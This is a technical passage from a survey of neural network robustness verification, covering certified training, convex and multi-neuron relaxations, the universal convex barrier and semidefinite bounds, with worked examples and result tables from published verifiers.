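Salman and colleagues concede that the limit may not matter if the goal is to train networks with low certified error, because training could produce networks on which the relaxation is accurate. They cite Gowal and colleagues' success with interval bounds as an example.

Their own measurements support this. On the network trained against the dual bound at ε = 0.1, LP-ALL's bound was within 2.8 percentage points of the exact error. On a version trained and tested at ε = 0.3, the difference was only 0.32 points, but that network misclassified 39.22% of unperturbed digits, compared with 2.05% for the normally trained one.

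The results in *CTBENCH* show the same trade-off with better training methods.

| Dataset and ε | Training | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD | 99.47% | about 0% | 98.97% |
| | IBP | 98.87% | 98.26% | 98.27% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

On MNIST, certified training lowers standard accuracy by less than one percentage point, and a better verifier could certify almost no additional inputs for the resulting network. On CIFAR-10, it lowers standard accuracy by almost ten points, and the network also withstands fewer attacks than the PGD-trained one. So training can avoid the limit, but on harder tasks the resulting network is less accurate.

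*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) analyzes how training tightens interval bounds in deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. Before training, the tightness of these bounds falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, and IBP training increases it. The result does not extend to the triangle program, which is already exact on such networks.

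### Functions that no network can make exact

Training can only find a network that suits the relaxation if one exists. Baader and colleagues studied which functions can be represented by a ReLU network for which a relaxation gives exact bounds. They call the analysis of a network precise if the computed minimum and maximum equal the true ones on every box in the network's domain.

#### One input

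With one input, precise networks exist for large families of functions made of finitely many straight pieces. Even IBP can be precise if the function never decreases. The building block is a step that rises from 0 at p to β at q:

β − ReLU(β − β·ReLU(x − p)/(q − p)).

The inner ReLU cuts off values below 0, and the outer one cuts off values above β. Any nondecreasing function of this type is a constant plus a sum of such steps. Every step is lowest at the left end of an interval and highest at the right end, so adding up their ranges gives the exact range of their sum.

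IBP cannot be precise for |x|, whichever network computes it. The triangle relaxation is precise for |x|, and for every other convex piecewise linear function of one variable, if the function is written as a linear term plus ReLUs with positive weights. Each ReLU can be active to the left or to the right of its kink, so a function with k kinks has 2^k such networks.

A relaxation with a single lower line is more restrictive. Both of these expressions equal |x|:

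ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and 2·ReLU(x) − x.

On the interval from −1 to 1, the triangle relaxation gives the exact minimum, 0, for both expressions. Fixing the lower slope at 0 still gives 0 for the first expression but gives −1 for the second. Baader and colleagues left open whether the triangle relaxation can be precise for functions of one variable that are neither convex nor monotone.

#### The maximum of two inputs

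The function max(x₁, x₂) is convex and never decreases in either input. Its exact range on a box is easy to find, because its minimum is at the lower corner and its maximum is at the upper corner. Yet Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network computing it has a precise triangle analysis.

The proof assumes that such a network exists and focuses on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, where the maximum has its kink. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions and is linear on each, so some point on the diagonal has a small square around it in which every neuron either keeps its state or switches exactly on the diagonal. If the square is small enough, the computed bounds also show that the neurons that keep their state are stable.

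Within this square, each remaining ReLU has its kink at d = x₁ − x₂ = 0. A sum of such ReLUs in one layer equals

γd + α·ReLU(d)

for some numbers γ and α. Applying another ReLU to this expression gives a function of the same form. One can therefore collapse the network layer by layer, and Baader and colleagues show that no replacement loosens the triangle bounds. What remains is

b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + α·ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

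This equals the maximum on both sides of the diagonal only if b and w₁ are 0 and w₂ and α are 1. The result is the running example m, whose triangle bound on the unit square is 1.5, although its true maximum is 1. The original network's bounds can be no tighter than the collapsed network's, so they were not precise either.

This error does not arise for convex functions of one input, because the upper side of every triangle touches its ReLU at the same two inputs, the ends of the interval. In m, the upper side touches the ReLU at the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the relaxed sum is largest at (1, 1), where the upper side is ½ above the ReLU.

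#### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem depends on the requirement that the bounds be exact on every box. For a single box, clipping the output is enough. The network

1 − ReLU(1 − m(x))

equals m on the unit square, and because the outer ReLU is never negative, the triangle program gives the exact maximum of 1 there. Now let both inputs range only from ¼ to ¾. The program's bound on m is then 1, so the outer neuron is stably active and the clipping has no effect. The bound is still 1, although the true maximum is ¾.

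Mao and colleagues extend the barrier to joint constraints. They use a similar clipping construction for layerwise multi-neuron relaxations, but note that it is impractical because it requires knowing the exact bounds in advance.

The theorem is also consistent with a small error. By the 2020 approximation theorem for IBP, some network that approximates the maximum on a bounded region has interval bounds as close to the true range as desired. For m itself, the error shrinks with the input set. On a square of side s centred on the diagonal, the triangle bound is s/2 too high.

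## Relaxations that treat several variables jointly

The triangle program puts the maximum of m at 1.5 because it limits y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) only through the difference x₁ − x₂. A constraint that uses x₂ on its own can do better. On the unit square,

y ≤ 1 − x₂,

because y is either 0 or x₁ − x₂, and neither exceeds 1 − x₂. Adding x₂ to both sides gives m ≤ 1, which is the true maximum.

This inequality links one neuron to several of its inputs. Other methods link several neurons in the same layer. Both kinds of constraint can give tighter bounds than any single-neuron relaxation.

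### One neuron and all its inputs

Suppose a neuron computes y = ReLU(w·x + b), and each input xᵢ ranges from Lᵢ to Uᵢ. Ross Anderson and colleagues first described the convex hull of all possible pairs (x, y) using the on/off switch δ from the mixed-integer encoding. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) then described it in terms of x and y alone. As in the triangle relaxation, the lower bounds are y ≥ 0 and y ≥ w·x + b, but a family of inequalities replaces the single upper bound.

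Let dᵢ = |wᵢ|(Uᵢ − Lᵢ), the most that input i can change the pre-activation value z. Let tᵢ be the position of xᵢ in its interval, from 0 at the end that makes z smallest to 1 at the end that makes z largest. Then z = l + Σ dᵢtᵢ, where l is the lower bound on z from interval arithmetic.

Now choose a set I of inputs and one more input h outside it. Let c be l plus the sum of dᵢ over all inputs outside I. If 0 ≤ c < d_h, the hull has the inequality

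y ≤ Σ dᵢtᵢ + c·t_h,

where the sum runs over I. Since the ReLU is convex and the right-hand side is linear, we only have to check the corners of the box, where every t is 0 or 1. If t_h = 1, the right-hand side counts every input outside I at its maximum, so it is at least z. If t_h = 0, then z is at most Σ dᵢtᵢ + c − d_h, which is less than the right-hand side. The right-hand side is never negative, so the inequality holds in both cases.

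For x₁ − x₂ on the unit square, t₁ = x₁ and t₂ = 1 − x₂, both d's are 1, and l = −1. The two possible choices of I and h give y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ 1 − x₂. The average of these two inequalities is the upper side of the triangle, y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2.

The improvement can grow with the number of inputs. Let n inputs range from 0 to 1, with n even, and let z be their sum minus n/2. If half the inputs are 1 and half are 0, then z = 0 and the true output is 0. The triangle allows any output from 0 to n/4 at this point, while the hull allows only 0.

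#### Finding a violated inequality

A neuron with 10 inputs can have up to 1,260 of these inequalities, and one with 100 inputs about 5 × 10³⁰, but a verifier does not have to list them. Given a candidate solution, it sorts the inputs by tᵢ, smallest first, and adds them to I until the next one would make c negative. That next input is h, and the resulting inequality is the tightest one at this point. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show how to find it without a full sort, in time proportional to the number of inputs. A verifier can therefore solve the linear program with all the inequalities in polynomial time, at least in theory.

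The hull is derived by assuming that the inputs vary independently within their intervals. In deeper layers they do not, so a backward pass may give tighter bounds on z than interval arithmetic. When it does, the hull alone can be looser than the triangle, so *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2024) uses the constraints of both.

#### Propagation and linear programming

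Linear bound propagation can use only one linear upper bound per neuron at a time, so it has to choose among the inequalities. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' method FastC2V starts with DeepPoly's linear bounds. A backward pass gives a numerical bound and the input at which the relaxed problem attains it. A forward pass using the same linear bounds then gives every neuron's value in the relaxed solution. If a neuron's value violates any of the hull's inequalities, FastC2V uses the most violated one as the neuron's new upper bound and repeats the backward pass.

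For m, the first pass gives a bound of 1.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, with y = ½. The most violated inequality there is y ≤ 1 − x₂, and using it in the second pass lowers the bound to 1. The other inequality, y ≤ x₁, would have raised the bound to 2. FastC2V keeps the best bound from all its passes, so a poor choice of inequality can't worsen the final bound.

OptC2V, a slower method from the same paper, solves the triangle program, adds the most violated inequality for every earlier neuron, and solves again. It does this three times for each bound. The next table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method certified, with the average time per image in brackets. The first two networks are fully connected and normally trained. The first has five hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and the second has eight of 200.

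| Method | MNIST, 5 × 100 | MNIST, 8 × 200 | MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 652 (7.4 s) | 359 (2.8 s) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57 s) | 691 (16 s) | 390 (15 s) |
| Triangle program | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 743 (25 s) | 373 (38 s) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 771 (102 s) | 398 (105 s) |
| No attack found | 842 | 911 | 831 | 482 |

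The triangle program in this table solves linear programs for every neuron, as LP-ALL does. On the first network, FastC2V took about a sixth of the time and certified 78 more images, so there are at least 78 images that no single-neuron relaxation could have certified. In the full experiment, FastC2V certified more images than the triangle program on six of the seven networks. The exception was the convolutional MNIST network, which was trained with a certified training method.

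### Dual solvers for the hull

OptC2V needs a linear-programming solver, which limits the size of the networks it can handle. De Palma and colleagues instead move the constraints into the objective with multipliers, as in the earlier duals. Every subset of a neuron's inputs has its own multiplier, so the dual has exponentially many variables. The paper gives two solvers that avoid storing them all.

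Active Set starts with only the multipliers for the triangle and sets the rest to zero. By weak duality, the bound is valid whichever multipliers it leaves out. After each inner minimisation, the solver finds the most violated inequality for each neuron at the resulting point. In the form with the switch δ, the corresponding subset contains exactly the inputs with tᵢ ≤ δ, so the search takes one comparison per input. The solver then adds the multipliers for these inequalities and continues. In the experiments, it added two per neuron every 450 steps, up to seven.

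Active Set needs more memory as it adds multipliers. The second solver, Saddle Point, avoids this by using Frank–Wolfe steps. It caps the sum of each neuron's multipliers, and each step moves part of the way towards a corner of the allowed region, where at most one of the neuron's exponentially many multipliers is nonzero. The same comparison rule finds that multiplier. The bound depends on the multipliers only through a few sums, so Saddle Point stores and updates those sums instead of the individual multipliers. If the cap is too low, it excludes the best multipliers, and the bound is looser but still valid.

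De Palma and colleagues compared the solvers with Gurobi on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 1.125/255. Gurobi solved the triangle program, added one inequality per neuron and solved again. After 600 steps, Active Set gave better bounds on average in about a twentieth of the time. Part of this advantage comes from the graphics processor, but Active Set also gave better bounds in less time on a CPU. On a network with two hidden layers of 7,000 neurons, memory limits restricted Active Set to one extra inequality per neuron, and its bounds were looser than Gurobi's on average. Saddle Point gave tighter bounds than both, in a fraction of Gurobi's time.

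### Constraints on groups of neurons

A relaxation that links each neuron only to its own inputs omits the relations between neurons in the same layer. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(s), where s ranges from −1 to 1, so the difference between their outputs is always zero. Each neuron has a single input, so its convex hull is the triangle. At s = 0, the triangles allow one output to be ½ and the other 0, which gives an upper bound of ½ on the difference. Constraining the two outputs to be equal removes this error.

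In 2019, Singh and colleagues introduced k-ReLU, which relaxes up to k unstable neurons of a layer together. Roth (2021), in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, explains that this helps because single-neuron methods find the limits of each neuron with a separate worst-case perturbation and so lose the correlations within a layer. But k-ReLU leaves the bound for m at 1.5. As Mao and colleagues point out, m has only one unstable neuron, and k-ReLU relates it only to its own pre-activation value.

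The earlier example with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, where both inputs range from −1 to 1, shows how the constraints arise. The triangles gave an upper bound of 3 on the sum of the two outputs, although the true maximum is 2. The pair (z₁, z₂) fills only the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2. The signs of z₁ and z₂ divide the diamond into four quadrants, and both ReLUs are linear in each. The convex hull of the four pieces has the inequality

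y₁ + y₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂ + 2)/2.

The right-hand side equals x₁ + 1, which is at most 2, so the bound is now exact.

#### Choosing the groups

A layer with 100 unstable neurons contains 161,700 groups of three, too many to process. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) extends k-ReLU with a sparser choice of groups and a faster way to compute the hulls. It divides a layer's neurons into sets, usually of 50 or 100 for ReLU networks, and chooses groups of three within each set so that any two groups share at most a fixed number of neurons. More groups and more overlap tighten the bounds but add constraints.

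For each group, the verifier needs the region that the pre-activation values can occupy. Computing the exact region takes too long, so both methods instead bound every sum in which each value has coefficient −1, 0 or 1. A group of two has eight such bounds, enough to describe the diamond exactly, and a group of three has 26. A fast method such as DeepPoly computes these bounds.

#### Approximating the hulls

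The convex hull for k neurons involves k pre-activation values and k outputs, so it lies in 2k dimensions, and the time to compute it exactly grows exponentially with the dimension. The exact computation takes several minutes for each group of four ReLUs. Müller and colleagues reduce this to under 50 milliseconds with two changes.

PRIMA adds the outputs one at a time, so some of the hulls it computes are in fewer than 2k dimensions. With two neurons, it first adds y₂ to each quadrant and joins the quadrants that differ only in the sign of z₂. It then adds y₁ to the two resulting halves and joins them.

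The second is to approximate the hulls. Every polytope with the origin inside it has a dual polytope, whose corners correspond to the sides of the original. (This is separate from the dual bounds above.) A smaller dual means a larger original, and the hull of two polytopes corresponds to the intersection of their duals. PRIMA computes this intersection in one step and may miss some of its corners. The dual it obtains is then too small, so the hull is too large, which loosens the relaxation but keeps it sound. The result is exact in up to three dimensions.

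PRIMA adds the constraints from all the groups to a linear program for the whole network. Because PRIMA computes the hulls so much faster, most of its running time goes to solving the linear program. The next table compares PRIMA with kPoly, the verifier based on k-ReLU, on the same four networks and 1,000 images as before.

| Network | kPoly | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 441 (307 s) | 510 (159 s) |
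| MNIST, 8 × 200 | 506 (464 s) | 624 (395 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 736 (40 s) | 775 (11 s) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 399 (86 s) | 446 (13 s) |

PRIMA also certified more images than OptC2V on all four networks. The group constraints may not explain all of that gain, because on the fully connected networks PRIMA also tightens the pre-activation bounds with linear programs and, in the second layer, a mixed-integer encoding. Results were mixed against β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors and splits the problem into cases. On two other CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 images each, PRIMA certified 57 images to β-CROWN's 43 on the first and 43 to 46 on the second.

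To handle other activation functions, PRIMA needs only linear bounds on each piece of their range. On tanh and sigmoid networks for MNIST, it certified 14 to 34 more images out of 100 than DeepPoly. On one tanh network, the count rose from 18 to 52, while the time per image rose from 0.4 to 183 seconds. PRIMA also handled a network of about 107,000 neurons that predicts steering angles from camera images. At ε = 2/255, it narrowed the average proven range of angles from 19.63° to 16.54°.

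### Joint constraints for a few chosen neurons

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, published in May 2026, reduces the computation further by using joint constraints for only two or three neurons at a time. It chooses them with a rule adapted from branch and bound, where verifiers pick a neuron to split. The rule scores each unstable neuron by estimating the range of the output with that neuron on and with it off. It then takes the highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score.

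The method fixes the coefficients of each joint inequality in advance and computes only the constant. Two neurons give four combinations of coefficients, and three give 20. To find the constant, it computes a dual bound for every on/off combination of the chosen neurons and keeps the loosest, so the inequality holds for every combination. It then uses linear programs to tighten the bounds on individual neurons and can repeat the procedure up to ten times.

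The experiments used the verifier Marabou on 344 robustness queries, with a limit of 235 minutes each. The networks were MNIST classifiers with at most 800 hidden neurons and various activation functions. The partial method ran only once, before the first split, and DeepPoly computed all later bounds. Marabou solved 301 queries this way, compared with 202 when it used DeepPoly throughout. A version with joint constraints for nearly all unstable neurons solved only 94, because computing the constraints took so long.

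The advantage varied across networks and queries. On a network with eight layers of leaky ReLUs, the partial method solved 98 of 100 queries, DeepPoly solved 33, and the full version solved none. On a network with bilinear and softmax layers, the full version solved all 36 queries and the partial method solved 29. DeepPoly alone was faster on many easy queries. The experiments did not include PRIMA or β-CROWN, so they do not show how the method compares with the strongest verifiers.

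### The universal convex barrier

Larger groups give tighter bounds, but Mao and colleagues prove that the bounds are not always exact, even when a relaxation takes the convex hull of an entire layer at once.

In their example, x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1, and the first hidden layer computes

v₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5),
v₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |v₁ − 1| + |v₂ − 1|, using two ReLUs for each absolute value. If v₁ or v₂ is zero, its term is 1, so the output is at least 1. If both are positive, then v₁ + v₂ = −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so the output is 2 − v₁ − v₂ and is again at least 1. The input (−1, 0) gives v₁ = v₂ = ½ and an output of 1, so the true minimum is 1.

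The input (−1, −1) gives (v₁, v₂) = (2, 0), and the input (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). Any convex set that contains these two points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the rest of the network outputs 0. Constraints on later layers cannot exclude the midpoint, because they have to be valid for every point that the earlier constraints allow. The relaxed lower bound is therefore at most 0.

Multiplying the output by a constant can make the error arbitrarily large, so Mao and colleagues also consider the width of the computed range divided by the width of the true range, a ratio that rescaling does not change. They prove that this ratio can be arbitrarily large too.

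#### Padding with identity layers

A relaxation that takes the convex hull of several consecutive layers together could solve this example. If it covers the whole network, its bounds are always exact. Mao and colleagues show that covering only a fixed fraction of the layers, however large, does not guarantee exact bounds.

They separate the two parts of the network with identity layers, which copy v₁ and v₂ and do not change the function. With enough of these layers, no block of layers that the relaxation treats jointly spans both parts. The two parts are then connected only through the set of values that the relaxation allows for the copies. This set is convex, so it contains (1, 1), and the bound is again at most 0.

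The example has five layers, counting linear and ReLU steps separately. Adding 55 identity layers is enough against a relaxation that treats 90% of the layers jointly. The padded network has 60 layers, and the relaxation handles blocks of 54 layers, one fewer than the number of identity layers.

So for any fraction below one and any given amount, the error on some network exceeds that amount. Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier and extend it to sigmoid and tanh networks. They also formalised all their theorems and proofs in Lean, a computer proof checker.

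The theorem rules out a complete verifier that relies on such a relaxation alone. It does not show that the error is large on typical trained networks, which rarely contain dozens of layers that only copy their inputs. A certificate needs only a positive bound, not an exact one. On the convolutional MNIST network, PRIMA certified 775 images as robust, and attacks showed that at most 804 could be.

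### Exact bounds and fewer cases

Mao and colleagues also prove that one can always rewrite a network so that hulls of single layers give exact bounds on a given input set. Let A and B be the true minimum and maximum of the output v. The rewritten network ends with

A + ReLU(v − A) − ReLU(v − B),

which equals v whenever v lies between A and B. The difference between the two ReLUs is always between 0 and B − A. These are linear inequalities, so they still hold on the convex hull of the layer, however loose the bounds on v are. Like the earlier clipping of m, this requires the exact bounds in advance. And since clipping m already gave exact triangle bounds on the unit square, this theorem alone does not separate joint relaxations from weaker ones.

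Baader and colleagues proved that no ReLU network computing max(x₁, x₂) has exact triangle bounds on every box. The network m, which computes the maximum as x₂ + y with y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), does have exact bounds on every box if the relaxation uses the convex hull of one neuron and all its inputs. This is because the output is a linear function of the variables in the hull, and taking the hull does not change the minimum or maximum of a linear function. Mao and colleagues extend this to d inputs between 0 and 1 by taking the maximum of the first two, then the maximum of that result and the third, and so on. Each step needs a joint constraint for only one neuron.

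On the same network, joint relaxations reduce the number of cases that branch and bound needs. With a single-neuron relaxation, splitting one neuron leaves two problems, each a maximum of d − 1 inputs, and their bounds are still not exact. Exact bounds therefore take 2^(d−1) cases, or 1,024 for 11 inputs, compared with one case when using hulls of whole layers. For networks in general, Mao and colleagues prove only that the joint relaxation needs no more cases in the worst case than the single-neuron relaxation.

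That comparison assumes that a verifier closes a case only when its bounds are guaranteed to be exact. In practice, it can close a case as soon as the lower bound is positive, so the saving may be smaller. Each joint bound also takes longer to compute. De Palma and colleagues measured the net effect on 100 properties of a CIFAR-10 network with 3,172 ReLUs. Adding Active Set to a dual solver for the triangle relaxation reduced the average number of cases from about 68,600 to 10,400 and the average time from 827 to 415 seconds. The share of properties that reached the one-hour limit fell from 19% to 7%.

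These properties favour tight relaxations, because the benchmark's designers left out those that the triangle program could prove without splitting. But on a deeper network from the same benchmark, the verifier with Active Set was slower, averaging 200 seconds per property, than Xu and colleagues' verifier, which computes looser bounds much faster and averaged 57 seconds.

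## Semidefinite relaxations

Every constraint used so far, including the joint ones, is linear in the neurons' values. A semidefinite relaxation also has variables for the products of those values, so it can relate every pair of neurons in the network without first choosing which neurons to group.

### Products as matrix entries

A ReLU with pre-activation value z and output y satisfies

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y(y − z) = 0.

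A ReLU y = max(0, z) is equivalent to the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The equation forces y to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities rule out the smaller of the two. Limits l ≤ x ≤ u on an input can also be written as a quadratic constraint, (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, or x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. Linear and quadratic constraints can therefore describe the whole network exactly.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, turn this description into a convex problem. They collect the number 1, the inputs and the neuron outputs in a vector v and form the matrix P = vvᵀ, which contains the product of every two entries of v. For v = (1, x, y), the entries of P are 1, x, y, x², xy and y². Replacing each product by its matrix entry makes every constraint linear in P. If z = wx + b, for instance, y(y − z) = 0 becomes

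P[y²] = w·P[xy] + b·P[y].

A matrix P has the form vvᵀ if it has rank one and is positive semidefinite, meaning that cᵀPc ≥ 0 for every vector c. Only the rank condition is nonconvex. Dropping it leaves a semidefinite program, which has a linear objective, linear constraints and a positive semidefinite matrix as its variable. The entry P[xy] no longer has to equal x times y, but cᵀPc, which stands for the square (cᵀv)², still cannot be negative.

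### What the products add

For the running example m = x₂ + y, with z = x₁ − x₂, let s = 2y − z. The quadratic equation for the ReLU then becomes s² = z². With w = x₁ + x₂ − 1, we have

m = ½ + (w + s)/2,

and the limits on the inputs imply (x₁ − x₂)² + w² ≤ 1. Attaching a multiplier μ > 0 to the equation s² = (x₁ − x₂)² gives

m ≤ ½ + μ + (w/2 − μw²) + (s/2 − μs²) ≤ ½ + μ + 1/(8μ),

because each bracket is at most 1/(16μ). With μ = ½ the bound is 1.25. The best choice, μ = √2/4, gives (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.21, which is also the optimum of the semidefinite program. The triangle program gives 1.5, and the true maximum is 1.

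Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the difference with two neurons used earlier, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. For a fixed input, the triangle program lets the two outputs vary independently, but the semidefinite program links them through P. With both inputs between −1 and 1, the semidefinite bound on the sum of the outputs is 1 + √2, or about 2.41, compared with a triangle bound of 3 and a true maximum of 2.

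For a single ReLU with input z between l < 0 and u > 0, the triangle relaxation is at least as tight as the semidefinite one. At z = 0, the triangle allows an output of up to −lu/(u − l), while the semidefinite program allows up to √(−lu)/2. These limits are equal if u = −l, but with l = −0.1 and u = 1 the triangle's is 0.09 and the semidefinite program's is 0.16. A verifier can combine the benefits of both relaxations by adding the triangle's upper side to the semidefinite program as a linear constraint.

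The advantage of the semidefinite program over the triangle program can grow with the size of the network. Suppose we want to bound the sum of the outputs y of one hidden layer with d inputs x between −1 and 1, h neurons, no biases, and a matrix W of random weights of 1 or −1. Each pre-activation value ranges from −d to d, so at x = 0 the triangles allow every output to be d/2, for a total of hd/2. In the semidefinite program, summing the quadratic equations over the neurons gives ‖y‖² = y·Wx, so ‖y‖ is at most ‖W‖√d, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. For random signs, ‖W‖ is roughly √h + √d, and the sum of the outputs is at most √h·‖y‖, so the bound grows as h√d + d√h. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons, it is about 2,000, compared with at least 5,000 for the triangle program.

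### Trained networks and the cost of solving

Raghunathan and colleagues tested three fully connected MNIST networks on 1,000 images at ε = 0.1. Two had a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, and the third, trained with PGD, had three hidden layers. The table shows the error under attack and the upper bounds on the worst-case error.

| Training | PGD attack | Semidefinite program | Triangle program |
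|---|---|---|---|
| Against an earlier semidefinite bound | 15% | 20% | 97% |
| Against Wong and Kolter's dual bound | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| Against PGD | 9% | 18% | 100% |

The semidefinite program gave useful bounds on all three networks, although none had been trained for it. The comparison on the PGD-trained network somewhat understates what the triangle program can do, because both methods took their pre-activation bounds from interval arithmetic. Later work got 78% from a triangle program on the same network by using better pre-activation bounds.

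Solving the semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image, compared with five minutes for the triangle program. Standard solvers use interior-point methods, whose running time on this program grows as n⁶ and memory as n⁴, where n is the number of neurons. Doubling the number of neurons therefore multiplies the running time by 64 and the memory by 16.

Depth causes a separate problem for interior-point methods, which need a feasible matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive (strict feasibility). No such matrix exists if, for example, the constraints force some neuron's output to be zero, because its row in P is then zero. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, measured how close networks with 20 neurons per layer come to losing strict feasibility. On MNIST images reduced to 5 by 5 pixels,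 a high-precision solver finished its strict-feasibility test on 98% of problems with eight layers, 18% with ten, where strict feasibility had essentially disappeared, and none with 16.

Ueda and colleagues changed the constraints and solved 88% of the problems that existing methods could not. They also concluded that the upper and lower limits on hidden neurons only do harm. This is hard to reconcile with Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments, in which leaving out the corresponding constraints pushed the error bound above 90%.

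### A dual bound from one eigenvalue

By weak duality, a verifier does not have to solve the semidefinite program. Attaching multipliers to the quadratic constraints gives a quadratic function to minimise, unlike the Lagrangian relaxation of the network equations, which splits into single neurons. After rescaling all N inputs and outputs to lie between −1 and 1, we can write the function as

c + ½vᵀMv,

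where c and the matrix M depend on the multipliers. Minimising this over a box is hard in general, but eigenvalues give a simple lower bound. If λ_min(M) is the smallest eigenvalue of M, then vᵀMv ≥ λ_min(M)·‖v‖², and ‖v‖² is at most N + 1. The function is therefore never below

c + ½(N + 1)·min(λ_min(M), 0).

Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, tighten this with another multiplier κᵢ ≥ 0 for each entry of v. Since vᵢ² ≤ 1, adding ½κᵢ(vᵢ² − 1) cannot raise the function. The bound becomes

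c − ½Σκᵢ + ½(N + 1)·min(λ_min(M + diag(κ)), 0),

where diag(κ) is the diagonal matrix with entries κᵢ. The best choice of multipliers attains the optimum of the semidefinite program.

The solver improves the multipliers by subgradient steps and can stop at any time. It never stores M, because iterative eigenvalue methods only need products of M with vectors, and each product takes a fixed number of forward and backward passes through the network. Memory use therefore grows linearly with the number of neurons. The final eigenvalue must be accurate, since an overestimate would make the bound invalid.

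This method achieved a certified accuracy of 88% on a PGD-trained convolutional network for MNIST at ε = 0.1, compared with 1% for linear programming. On a CIFAR-10 network with the same architecture and training, it achieved 40% at ε = 2/255, compared with 6% for linear programming.

### When the relaxation is exact

In *Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues instead restrict the multipliers to those that make the quadratic function convex, so that its minimum over the box is easy to find. They also prove that the best bound equals p* under certain conditions.

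For one hidden layer, let x* be a local minimum of the margin at which no pre-activation value is zero. Let gᵢ be the margin's slope in input coordinate i at x*, and let sⱼ be the absolute pre-activation value of neuron j, its distance from the kink. Let cⱼ be the absolute value of the neuron's output weight if that weight is negative, and zero otherwise. If

|gᵢ|/ε ≥ ‖W‖² · max over j of cⱼ/(2sⱼ)  for every i,

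then x* is the global minimum and the relaxation is exact. The condition favours steep margins, small input sets and neurons far from their kinks. Only negative output weights count against it, since the margin is convex without them.

For the function −ReLU(x + b), with x between −1 and 1, the minimum is at x = 1 and the condition reduces to 1 + b ≥ ½. With b = −¼, the condition holds and the relaxation is exact. With b = −¾, the condition fails, and Raghunathan and colleagues' program gives −⅓, while the true minimum is −¼. Adding the upper bound y ≤ ¼ on the neuron's output removes the error in this case, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

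Dvijotham and colleagues extend the theorem to deeper networks and argue that adversarial training makes the condition more likely to hold, because it tends to make a network locally linear. But the condition involves the worst-case input, so checking it requires a candidate for that input.

To keep the function convex with little computation, their solver splits the large matrix of second derivatives into blocks for neighbouring layers and requires diagonal dominance. A symmetric matrix is diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Every such matrix is positive semidefinite, but some positive semidefinite matrices are not diagonally dominant. In the 3-by-3 matrix of ones, for example, each diagonal entry is 1 while the other entries in its row sum to 2. The solver therefore excludes some admissible multipliers, which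 can loosen the bound but not invalidate it.

On the three MNIST networks above, the solver bounded the error at 16.32%, 18.97% and 67%. The first two bounds are lower than the interior-point solver's, although they cover all 10,000 test images rather than 1,000. On the deeper PGD-trained network, the restriction raised the bound from 18% to 67%, but the average time per image fell from about 8,100 seconds to 130. On three CIFAR-10 networks with 47,000 hidden units, the solver's error bounds were between five and six percentage points lower than the triangle program's.

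### Why Euclidean balls suit these methods

A Euclidean ball of radius ρ around x̂ is defined by one quadratic inequality, ‖x − x̂‖² ≤ ρ², which a semidefinite program can include exactly. Linear bound propagation also minimises its final linear function exactly over the ball, but the lines bounding each ReLU must hold throughout the surrounding box. In n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, a factor of 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

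#### SDP-CROWN

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, keep the backward pass of α-CROWN and change only the constant in each layer's linear bound. Suppose the pass needs a lower bound on c·ReLU(x), where x now stands for a layer's pre-activation values and lies in a ball with centre x̂ and radius ρ. α-CROWN supplies the slopes g, and the task is to find a constant h such that

c·ReLU(x) ≥ g·x + h  throughout the ball.

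Write each xᵢ as uᵢ − vᵢ, its positive part minus its negative part, and attach a multiplier λ/2 to the ball's inequality. Every coordinate then has its own small quadratic to minimise, and adding up the minima gives

h = −½[λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ],
φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, 0).

Any λ > 0 gives a valid constant. The method therefore adds only one parameter per layer, which gradient ascent can adjust together with the slopes.

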